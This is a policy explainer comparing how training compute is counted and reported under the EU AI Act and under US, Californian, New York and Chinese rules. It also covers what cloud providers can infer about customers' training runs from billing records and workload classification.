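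*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objects to the Commission's draft. It argues that developers rarely use a whole generated dataset and cannot isolate the compute used to generate the part they do use. The published rule largely avoids this problem because it also counts the compute used to generate rejected samples. A developer therefore only needs to log the jobs that generated data for the model, without tracing each sample to the final mixture.

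Generating synthetic data can take significant compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% as much compute as pre-training the model, but notes that phi-4 is a fairly extreme case. The data came from a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. A developer that buys output from another company's model usually can't find out how many FLOP it took. Casper and colleagues would let the developer estimate the number from the market price of compute and what it knows about the model.

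### Teacher models

In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". The student is trained on the scores that the teacher gives to possible next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. The compute used to train the student counts towards the total, but people disagree about whether to include the compute used to train the teacher and to run it to produce the scores.

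Casper and colleagues argue for counting everything, using the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 as an example. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. By Casper and colleagues' account, V3 owed much of its ability to distillation from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, and the published figure left out the cost of training R1. They warn that rules with a similar gap would encourage developers to move work into exempt activities.

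The Commission nonetheless excludes the teacher's training. Erben and colleagues also exclude it, because nobody can reliably convert compute spent on one model into an improvement in another. Counting the teacher in full would also mean that a teacher with five students added all its training compute to each of the five totals. If the teacher shared a base model with a student, the same pre-training could count twice.

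Erben and colleagues count the compute for running the teacher, but this seems inconsistent with their own test. A teacher that no longer changes gives the same scores for the same text, whatever state the student is in. The developer could store the scores and train another student on them, just as it could reuse synthetic text. Yet the compute for running the teacher would count towards the student's total if the teacher supplied scores, but not if it wrote text. Erben and colleagues list distillation among the problems that still need work.

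### Rollouts and merged models

Rollouts are the attempts at a task that a model generates during reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues count the computation used to generate them because rollouts reflect what the model can do at that moment and are much less useful for any other model. They apply the same reasoning to Tülu 405B, the refined version of Llama. Its developers collected answers from several models and had another model grade them. Other developers could reuse the graded answers, so the computation used to produce them doesn't count. The calculations that compare Tülu with its own earlier copy do count, because they are useful only for Tülu.

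The Commission doesn't mention rollouts, but its general rule should cover them because they clearly contribute to capabilities. The Commission does exempt the training of reward models, which score the rollouts. The Forum's May 2024 brief, written before reasoning models made rollouts a major use of compute, doesn't address them.

Merging combines the parameters of several trained models into one. Erben and colleagues would count the compute for a shared base model once and then add the compute for training specific to each part. For a mixture of experts that starts from existing models, they recommend counting only the largest model, because the combination mostly reuses abilities that its parts already have. Ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would then count as 10^25 FLOP, compared with 10^26 under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues concede that their approach could hide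 compute and say that regulators should reconsider it if developers exploit it.

### Safety training

Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, from the total so that a developer just below a threshold has no reason to skip it. The developer would have to justify, in an auditable report, its claim that the work did not also make the model more capable. Erben and colleagues oppose exemptions for safety work because its effects on safety and capabilities are hard to separate, and some safety techniques do improve capabilities.

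Exempting safety training would probably make little difference to totals for now. Tülu's preference training, which uses similar methods, took a tiny amount of compute compared with pre-training. Excluding that little compute would matter only for a model almost exactly at the threshold, and someone would still have to judge whether each technique qualifies. It seems simpler to count safety training like any other training, unless it comes to use much more compute.

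### Modification by another company

The Commission treats everything the original provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as part of the same model, even after release. If another company modifies the model, that company becomes the provider of the modified version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission expects a modification of that size to change the model significantly. The one-third threshold is indicative, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach it.

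A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took. If it can't estimate the figure either, the Commission sets the limit at a third of a legal threshold instead of a third of the original compute. For a model with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable class, that limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models the threshold is 10^23 FLOP, so the limit is only about 3.3 × 10^22. For example, if a model outside the systemic-risk class was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a company that knows this can use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider, while a company that can't estimate the figure reaches its limit at about a ninetieth of that.

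According to *Key concerns*, the draft guidelines would have added the original model's compute to the modification's. A small company that made a minor change to a model just below the threshold could then have become responsible for a systemic-risk model, and might have avoided small safety improvements for that reason. The one-third criterion largely removes this problem for outside companies, but not for the original provider, whose later training always counts.

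### One project under four sets of rules

A hypothetical project shows how much these choices matter. A company trains a large teacher model that it never releases. It uses the teacher to write private training text and supply scores for distillation, then pre-trains a smaller student on the result. It merges a specialised branch into the student and applies reinforcement learning and safety training to the merged model. During the project, it also runs scaling experiments and abandons one version. All amounts are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the AI Act's threshold is 10 units.

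| Item | Spent | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Scaling experiments | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Abandoned version | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Private synthetic text, including rejected samples | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Training the teacher | 9.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.0 |
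| Running the teacher for distillation | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement-learning rollouts | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement-learning updates | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Specialised branch | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Safety training | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **21.4** | **7.8** | **10.6** | **9.1** | **21.3** |

The model is below the threshold under the Forum's brief and the Joint Research Centre study, and above it under the other two. The total in the Forum's column excludes the synthetic text, the compute used to run the teacher, and the rollouts because the brief doesn't mention them. If the company included them, the total would be 10.6, the same as under the Commission's guidelines. The Commission's figure also depends on interpretation, because the guidelines don't name rollouts or running a teacher. Without those two items, it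 would be 9.3, below the threshold.

Training the teacher accounts for most of the gap between the Commission's total and that of Casper and colleagues, whose total would be 12.3 without it. The Commission's 30% margin of error around 10.6, from about 7.4 to 13.8, includes all three lower totals. Counting teachers therefore changes the total much more here than counting experiments does.

The 20% rule could lower the Joint Research Centre figure further. Erben and colleagues write that developers may leave minor items out of detailed tracking, and seem to let them omit these items from the total as well. The company could then omit up to 1.8 of its 9.1 and report 7.3. A model with a full count of up to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP could fall below the threshold this way. That is a large allowance for a rule justified by measurement error, since omissions only reduce the total, while measurement errors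 can also increase it.

Suppose another company then licenses the model and uses 2.0 to train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, that company doesn't become a provider, because 2.0 is less than a third of 10.6. If the original company did the same training, its total would rise from 10.6 to 12.6 under the guidelines. On the Joint Research Centre's count, its total would rise from 9.1 to 11.1 and cross the threshold.

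### Broad and narrow counting

The main argument for a broad count is that exempting some activities gives developers a reason to do more of their work under those exemptions, or to describe it that way, which makes the reported total less informative. Casper and colleagues extend this concern to open releases, suggesting that regulators still count resources that the developer itself released shortly before the project began, for instance within the previous six months. They also treat several companies in a formal partnership as one developer.

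A narrow count is less work for developers, who need detailed records only for the work that shaped the final model. Erben and colleagues expect regulatory reporting to require more documentation and traceability than companies' internal estimates do now, and want a high bar for adding techniques to the definition. They also worry about discouraging useful methods. If merging two models doubles the reported compute without doubling the model's abilities, developers near a threshold may avoid merging. A narrow count also avoids penalising a company for experimenting a lot, which could otherwise make its models look more capable than they are.

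Both approaches leave difficult cases. A broad count requires developers to assign shared research to particular models, and Casper and colleagues accept that some of this will remain ambiguous. Their fifth principle is therefore probably the most useful. With an itemised report like the table above, a regulator can calculate the total under any of the four sets of rules, and recalculate it if the rules change. Omissions are also easier to spot in an itemised report than in a single number. The developer has to label its jobs by purpose, but for most items it has to do that under any of these rules to know what it may exclude.

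### Does the total still track capability?

Epoch AI argues in an article that even a complete and agreed total may be a poor guide to what a model can do. It wrote the article with contributors to a policy newsletter from Google DeepMind, which develops models subject to compute thresholds. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99% of training compute, and adding more pre-training compute fairly reliably produced a better model. The article identifies three problems that have since weakened the link between compute and capability.

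A FLOP does not have the same effect at every stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while its reasoning model o1 scored 77% in its high-effort setting. Epoch thinks that o1 was probably built on GPT-4o and that its reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. If so, the two models' totals differ by less than the European Commission's margin of error. However, the difference in scores may not be due to training alone, because o1 also used more compute to answer each question.

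Epoch also reports that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. At those rates, reasoning training that started at 10% of pre-training compute would have caught up within half a year. After that, it could have kept growing that fast only if the developer's entire training budget grew at a similar rate. Reasoning training may well have become a large part of the total, but counting it also becomes more important as its share grows.

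Another problem is that some compute, such as that used for distillation, synthetic data and reward models, falls outside the usual categories of pre-training and post-training. DistilBERT, a distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the teacher's training compute. If that ratio held for current models, a teacher trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could produce a student that needed only 9 × 10^23, far below the EU threshold. The ratio may not hold, because DistilBERT is a small, early model. The Commission's guidelines count the compute used to generate private synthetic data but not the compute used to train teachers and reward models, so they solve only part of the problem. Epoch's estimates leave out synthetic data generation.

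The third problem is that what a model can do in practice depends on the software around it. A coding assistant that can run programs and search files can do much more than the same model on its own, without any further training.

*The Inference Gap*, a poster by Caparelli Piochi at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes a related argument about compute used after release. The same model can give better answers if it reasons for longer or produces many answers and selects the best. The poster's main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after training with about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a third of the EU threshold. The example shows that a model below the threshold can match a leading one, but it doesn't show how much of R1's ability comes from inference, because R1 also went through extensive reasoning training.

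According to the poster, a single AI agent task can involve hundreds of model calls, and total inference can far exceed the training budget. Inference could plausibly exceed the training budget across all of a model's users, but not in one such task. A model with 50 billion active parameters uses about 10^11 FLOP per token, so it would have to process about 35 trillion tokens to match the compute used to train R1.

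Adding inference to the training total would not solve the problem. Total inference depends on how many people use a model, so a popular but weak model would accumulate compute without becoming more capable. Caparelli Piochi instead proposes that providers declare the largest amount of reasoning they allow per call, test for dangerous capabilities at that setting, and log the model's reasoning in high-risk uses. The first measure works only where the provider controls the hardware, because users can set their own limits once a developer has released a model's parameters. The proposals also leave distillation to a separate rule on disclosing where a model came from.

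Defenders of compute thresholds can accept most of this, since a total used only as a first filter doesn't have to predict abilities precisely. Epoch itself expects the developers that spend the most on compute to keep producing the most capable models. The AI Act also lets the Commission classify a model below the threshold, such as R1, as a systemic risk on other grounds.

This defence is weaker for a distilled student, which may be very capable and still have a total too low to draw scrutiny. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because a threshold low enough to include such students would also include many ordinary models. Requiring the developer to name the teacher would be more useful, and would avoid the question of how to divide the teacher's compute. The Commission may soon review the threshold. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026)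 lists a review among the year's priorities, citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex.

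## Who must report compute today, and to whom?

As of December 2026, the European Union requires developers of the largest models to report a training total in FLOP. California uses such a total to decide which developers its law covers, but doesn't require them to submit it. China collects figures on hardware capacity from the operators of computing facilities, but these don't cover what was trained on the hardware. From 2023, the US federal government planned broader reporting than any of these, but in January 2025 President Trump revoked the order behind the plan.

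### The EU threshold and the duty to notify

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and so belongs to the systemic-risk class. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists this threshold. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

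The number of models above a fixed threshold grows quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that about 30 models were above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, two of them above 10^26. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training released models, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. Not all of these would fall under the Act, since some developers will not offer their models in Europe.

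Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it picks out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Kumar and Manning find that a relative threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would come close to this, taking in about 14 to 16 new models a year. But to apply it, developers would need to know the size of the largest run, which may well be a competitor's secret. A fixed threshold is easier to comply with, even if it needs regular revision.

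According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Act requires a provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider should report the estimated FLOP to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how it made the estimate. The same guidelines allow an error of 30%, so the second figure adds little information.

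A provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to show that the model falls short of the most advanced ones or is harmless for some other reason, and the Commission does not accept safety measures as such a reason. The extra duties for systemic-risk models apply while the Commission considers the argument. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company.

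The public learns much less than the Commission does. The Act requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets, but it does not require the list to include compute figures.

All these duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. The European Commission interprets this broadly to include models that a company uses internally to provide a service to others. A developer that trains a very large model only for its own research, and never uses it for anything that reaches Europe, would probably not have to report it.

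### When does a developer know that it will cross the threshold?

The two-week deadline runs from when a developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, and outsiders can't easily tell when that is. Erben and colleagues identify six points in a large model's development when the developer's knowledge improves. The timing of these points is approximate and varies between companies.

| Point | Timing | What the developer knows |
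|---|---|---|
| 1. Infrastructure planning | 3–12 months before training | Design concepts, approximate parameter count, maximum compute available |
| 2. Architectural design | 1–3 months before | Model architecture, rough parameter count, amount of training data |
| 3. Scaling experiments | 2–6 weeks before | Training settings and a tested architecture |
| 4. Commitment of resources to pre-training | Days to 2 weeks before | Final configuration and committed chips |
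| 5. Start of training | Day 0 | First measurements of actual use |
| 6. Completion | Usually 2–6 months after the start | Final total |

They recommend the fourth point as the trigger. By then the developer can estimate the total with high confidence but has not yet used most of the compute. The estimate is very uncertain at the first point, and at the last it is exact but comes too late for a regulator to act before training.

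The Commission's guidelines come close to this recommendation. The Commission reasons that developers plan a large run and allocate compute to it in advance, so a provider should estimate the total before the run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

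Even so, the notification may arrive after training has begun. If a company commits its chips three days before the start and takes the full two weeks to notify, the Commission learns of the run on the eleventh day of training, when a 90-day run is about an eighth complete. The Act tells providers to notify without delay, but the Commission cannot count on having time to prepare.

For the largest developers, the fourth point also seems later than necessary. Uncertainty matters only if it could put the total on the other side of the threshold. A company planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would still reach 10^25 if its estimate were ten times too high, so it arguably knows at the infrastructure stage, months before training, that it will meet the threshold. The guidelines can be read to require notification then, because under them a notification may be due once a provider can reasonably foresee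 that its model is likely to meet the threshold. The fourth point suits a developer whose plans are close to 10^25 FLOP, because scaling experiments can change whether it expects to reach the threshold.

A company might update one model continuously, adding compute for years without a clear start or end, so that there is no single moment when it commits to the training. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a company give notice when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period. A model can also cross the threshold after release. If a provider trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later decides to use another 2 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning, it has to notify the Commission once it knows that the new training will cross the threshold.

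Early notification makes it harder for a provider to argue that its model is an exception, because there is no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues suggest that it could compare the planned design with existing models. They would also have the provider submit more than the guidelines request:

- the chips and network allocated to each training phase;
- the expected utilisation and numerical precision;
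- the assumptions behind the estimate, including the dataset size and the expected rate of hardware failures;
- the shortest and longest planned duration, with milestones.

The Commission could use this information to recalculate the total itself. It may not be able to do so from a single FLOP figure and a description of the method, although it can request the rest later.

### Documentation of compute and energy

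Article 53 sets a separate duty that covers many more models. The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the compute used for training, the training time and the energy consumption. National authorities can ask the AI Office to obtain the documents, but the public has no right to see the compute figure, and the summary that providers must publish concerns the training data.

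Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this documentation if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and usage information, do not charge for the model, and the model is not in the systemic-risk class. Apertus, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, probably qualifies. Its developers published their compute figures anyway, but another open-source developer could train a model just below 10^25 FLOP without having to report its total compute to anyone.

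Providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. These include Llama 3.1 405B, although it is over the systemic-risk threshold.

The energy figure is an independent check on the compute figure only if the provider didn't calculate one from the other. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use the energy figure to infer how long the chips ran, and so make its own estimate of the FLOP. But a provider that doesn't know its energy consumption may base the figure on the compute used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A provider that understated its compute would then understate its energy by the same proportion. The AI Office would need to know whether the energy figure came from an electricity meter or a calculation.

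### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request documentation, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market, and that the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

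In the first month, the AI Office used its power to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned the safety and security of models, including external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. None of these accounts mentions a dispute over a compute figure.

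If the AI Office doubted a figure, it could ask for the inputs to both standard calculations. Erben and colleagues consider this highly feasible under existing powers. But the provider supplies all the inputs, so a provider willing to falsify one number could falsify the others to match. They conclude that comparing documents cannot reliably detect fraud, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

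Records from cloud companies would be more independent, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary scheme in which AI developers ask their cloud suppliers for records as proof of compliance. This would be useful for honest developers but would not help much with one that had something to hide.

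Unreported runs are a different problem, because there is no figure to check. For now, tips from employees may be the most practical way to find them. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* describes a confidential channel for technology workers to report possible violations to the Commission, and says that the AI Office has gained 38 staff. A large training run involves many people, so complete secrecy is hard, but few of them may know the total compute or what the law requires.

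### US federal rules that did not last

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required two kinds of reports to the federal government. Companies training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations had to describe that work, how they protected the model, and the results of its safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies with large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, whether or not they were training a model.

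The cluster threshold was a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second and a minimum network speed. Reaching that peak speed would take about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, or about half as many at their 8-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The government would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could carry out a reportable run, which could have helped it notice a missing report.

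In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report every quarter on the large training runs and clusters that they had or planned for the next six months. The rule was meant to carry out an instruction in the 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule.

Fist explains in *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* that an earlier proposal, from January 2024, would have required US cloud providers to identify their customers. Providers would also have had to report to the Commerce Department within 15 days when they knew of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potentially dangerous capabilities. The report would have included the customer's identity, the compute, the expected start and end dates, and the security of the model's parameters. Foreign resellers of US cloud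 services would have had to meet the same requirements.

This would have moved the reporting duty from the developer, which reports on its own training run under the AI Act and the 2023 order, to the supplier, which would have reported on its customer's. Fist identifies several difficulties with the proposal. It described the models by their capabilities and by a size of at least "tens of billions" of parameters, without a compute threshold that a provider could apply in advance. A provider also can't easily tell what a customer intends to do with the chips. Some of the required details concern how the customer trains its model, and a foreign AI company may not want to share that information with a US cloud company that competes with it.

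The Commerce Department had not finalised this rule by January 2025 either. The rule was meant to implement two orders, and the revocation removed only the one that called for reports on training runs. The other, which Trump issued in 2021, concerned identifying foreign cloud customers.

The Biden administration also used 10^26 FLOP in its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which placed export controls on the parameters of models above that threshold. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the framework. The framework restricted exports more than it required reporting, but a developer would still have needed to calculate a model's training compute to know whether the controls applied.

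### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026. It also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but only to define which developers it covers. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model for which it has used, or intends to use, that much compute, so unlike under the AI Act, it can be covered without releasing the model.

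Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, covering matters such as its intended uses and restrictions. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally. None of these documents has to contain a FLOP figure.

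Suppose a company with revenue of $1 billion trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and releases it in both California and the EU. The company must report that figure to the European Commission. California receives the company's safety documents and can infer from them that the total is probably above 10^26, but not whether it is 2 × 10^26 or 10^27. Llama 3.1 405B, at roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU threshold but below California's.

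*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies a role in verifying their claims. This is meant to produce evidence for later policy. According to the report, one of the important choices California still faces in implementing the law is which companies it should cover.

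Because developers do not submit a compute figure, the state relies largely on them to judge whether they are covered. This hardly matters for the best-known companies, which clearly train very large models. It could matter for a less prominent developer close to 10^26 FLOP, which might leave part of its training out of its count and conclude that the law doesn't apply. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but would first need reason to suspect that the company had crossed the threshold. Requiring developers near the threshold to file an estimate with the state, even confidentially, would solve much of this problem with little extra burden.

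New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which developers it covers. Those developers must have safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Ziosi and colleagues count the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the state frameworks that SB 53 inspired.

### China's capacity statistics

In China, operators report their computing capacity to the industry ministry every quarter, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The statistics cover facilities that are running, under construction or planned. To combine different processors, the ministry counts each one at its theoretical peak speed in 32-bit arithmetic and gives the total in exaFLOP/s (10^18 FLOP/s).

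Officials also check these reports by visiting at least a tenth of machine rooms, chosen at random, and provincial authorities look at electricity and network-traffic meters. The EU has no comparable routine inspection of hardware. Inspections can confirm that the chips exist, and the meters give some idea of whether they are in use, but neither shows how much compute went into a particular model.

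The 32-bit convention makes the totals hard to compare with training figures. NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 67 trillion FLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, roughly a fifteenth of its 16-bit peak, and other chips have different ratios. To work out from a national total in 32-bit exaFLOP/s how quickly the same hardware could train a model, someone would also need a breakdown by type of chip and the exact conversion rules.

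A cluster's capacity also differs from the amount in use. Li and colleagues cite a study of Alibaba's clusters that followed 155,410 GPUs for six months. Some GPUs stood idle because they were scattered across different machines, lacked enough CPUs to support them, or were in the wrong part of the network for the waiting jobs. Alibaba also held some capacity in reserve, so only 68% of the GPUs were allocated to jobs. A new scheduling system raised the share to 93%.

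Allocated chips also do less computation than their peak speed allows. If jobs held 68% of a cluster's chips and ran at 40% utilisation, as Meta's Llama run did, the cluster would do about 27% of the computation it could do at peak speed. At 93% allocation and the same utilisation, it would do about 37%, but the operator would report the same capacity in both cases.

Li and colleagues work for a Shanghai company that is developing its own metering system, so they have an interest in showing that the official figures are inadequate. Their main criticism is fair, but it concerns uses the ministry did not design the statistics for. A quarterly total works for planning electricity supply or comparing regions, and it gives an upper limit on what a country could train. It can't show whether a particular developer has crossed a threshold, because the operator may not know what its customers ran,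 and the ministry asks only about the hardware.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Who reports | What | When | To whom | What the public sees | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP | Estimated training FLOP and method | Within two weeks of knowing | European Commission | A list of systemic-risk models, without required FLOP figures | Document requests and model evaluations; no routine hardware inspection |
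| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source models | Training compute, training time and energy | On request | AI Office | No compute figure | As above |
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety documents and incidents; no compute figure | At release; incidents normally within 15 days | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Safety frameworks and release reports | Penalties through the attorney general; no routine check of compute |
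| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers above 10^26 operations | Safety frameworks and incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | The public and the state | Safety frameworks | State enforcement |
| China, capacity statistics | Operators of computing facilities | Theoretical peak capacity | Quarterly | Industry ministry | National totals | Random inspection of at least a tenth of machine rooms; electricity and traffic meters |

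## What can a cloud provider or cluster operator see?

Developers report most of the compute figures that current laws require. If a developer rented its chips, a regulator could check its figures against the records that the cloud provider keeps for billing, repairs, capacity planning and fraud detection. But to learn what the chips were doing, the provider has to make inferences from signals such as power and network traffic, or read the customer's code and data.

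### What providers already record

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim and colleagues studied the privacy policies of large and small cloud companies and held six interviews with commercial providers. They sort the information a provider might have into five groups.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider hold it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
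| Billing data | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster readings | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node readings | Activity of each chip, memory traffic | Some providers do | Partly, probably at a cost in performance |
| Customer content | Code, training data, training settings | No, by design | Does not arise |

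Providers bill some nodes by the second or the hour and reserve others for days or months. They also meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster, and they know how the network connects the nodes. Two nodes that can't communicate can't have worked on the same parallel job, so the network layout helps a provider work out which nodes' hours might belong to the same training run.

How much a provider can read from the chips depends on the kind of rental. With virtual servers, the provider runs its own layer of software underneath the customer's. If the customer rents "bare metal" servers instead, it is responsible for all the software, and the provider keeps control of the network. A developer that rents thousands of whole machines may well choose bare metal, so the provider could lack chip readings for the customers a regulator cares about. It would still have billing records, network traffic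 data and usually power readings.

### From a bill to an upper bound

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 60 days. The bill shows 28.8 million GPU-hours, slightly fewer than Meta lists for Llama 3.1 405B. If every chip ran at its 16-bit peak speed the whole time, the total would be:

28.8 million × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP

At 40% utilisation, the estimate is about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, while the higher number is a ceiling. Both are above the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the customer could have trained a model presumed under the AI Act to carry systemic risk. California's threshold of 10^26 lies between them, so the customer's bill isn't enough to tell whether they reached it. A ceiling that holds for any number format would have to use the H100's 8-bit peak, which doubles the ceiling to about 2.05 × 10^26.

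The calculation is most useful for ruling customers out. Even at the H100's peak 8-bit throughput, 10^25 FLOP takes about 1.4 million H100-hours, or some 970 chips running for 60 days, so a customer that bought fewer hours can't have crossed the EU threshold on that provider's chips.

The choice of peak speed affects which customers a provider notices. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives the example of a customer who needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. At NVIDIA's 16-bit rating, about 38,000 would be enough. The example seems to be based on a slower chip, and a provider that copied its figure would overlook customers with 40,000 or 50,000 H100s.

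This kind of calculation is *theoretical* accounting, whereas *empirical* accounting uses readings from the machines: operation counters on the chips, memory traffic or power draw. Empirical figures can be much more accurate. Power doesn't rise in proportion to performance, though, so a provider would have to calibrate power readings for each type of chip. Empirical figures are still upper bounds, because the provider can't know which operations contributed to a model.

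The bill also doesn't show the purpose of the work, the model it produced or the number of runs. The customer in the example might have trained one model with 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or five models with about 8 × 10^24 FLOP each, none of which would cross the EU threshold. It might also have trained nothing and served chatbot users for two months. Conversely, one run can leave several records, as Apertus did on Alps.

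### Can a provider tell training from other work?

Workload classification means inferring what kind of task a chip or cluster is doing without reading the code or data. The order itself is a clue, since a customer who asks for tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network probably intends to train something large. Heim and colleagues expected frontier training in 2024 to have other recognisable features, such as fairly constant chip activity, regular patterns of communication between chips, and little internet traffic. Serving a model to the public, by contrast, depends on outside requests.

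Writers on this subject usually cite an accuracy of 95% for classifying workloads. The figure comes from classifiers that Weiss and colleagues trained in 2022 on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the classifiers distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures, while Ansari writes that they identified AI *training* across ten architectures. The first description suggests that the classifiers mainly had to tell one kind of model from another, and neither description supports the claim that they separated training from inference 95% of the time. Studies of other high-performance computing jobs reached similar accuracies, some using only power draw, but they also addressed a different question from the one a regulator would ask.

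Heim and colleagues caution that these results come mostly from jobs the researchers ran themselves, on only a few hardware configurations and with more uniform software and data than real customers use. Heim and colleagues also think a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a quarter, ten of them large training runs, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of the training runs and 95% of the other jobs. It will flag nine or ten of the training runs, along with about 500 other jobs. If the provider first excludes jobs too small to matter and 50 remain, the same classifier will produce only about two false alarms. Screening by size therefore reduces false alarms more than a somewhat better classifier would, although large jobs may be harder to tell apart because they resemble each other more.

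The process that Heim and colleagues suggest starts with this screening:

1. The provider lists the few hardware configurations on which a customer could train a frontier model efficiently.
2. It collects labelled examples of different jobs on those configurations.
3. It uses them to set simple limits or train a classifier.
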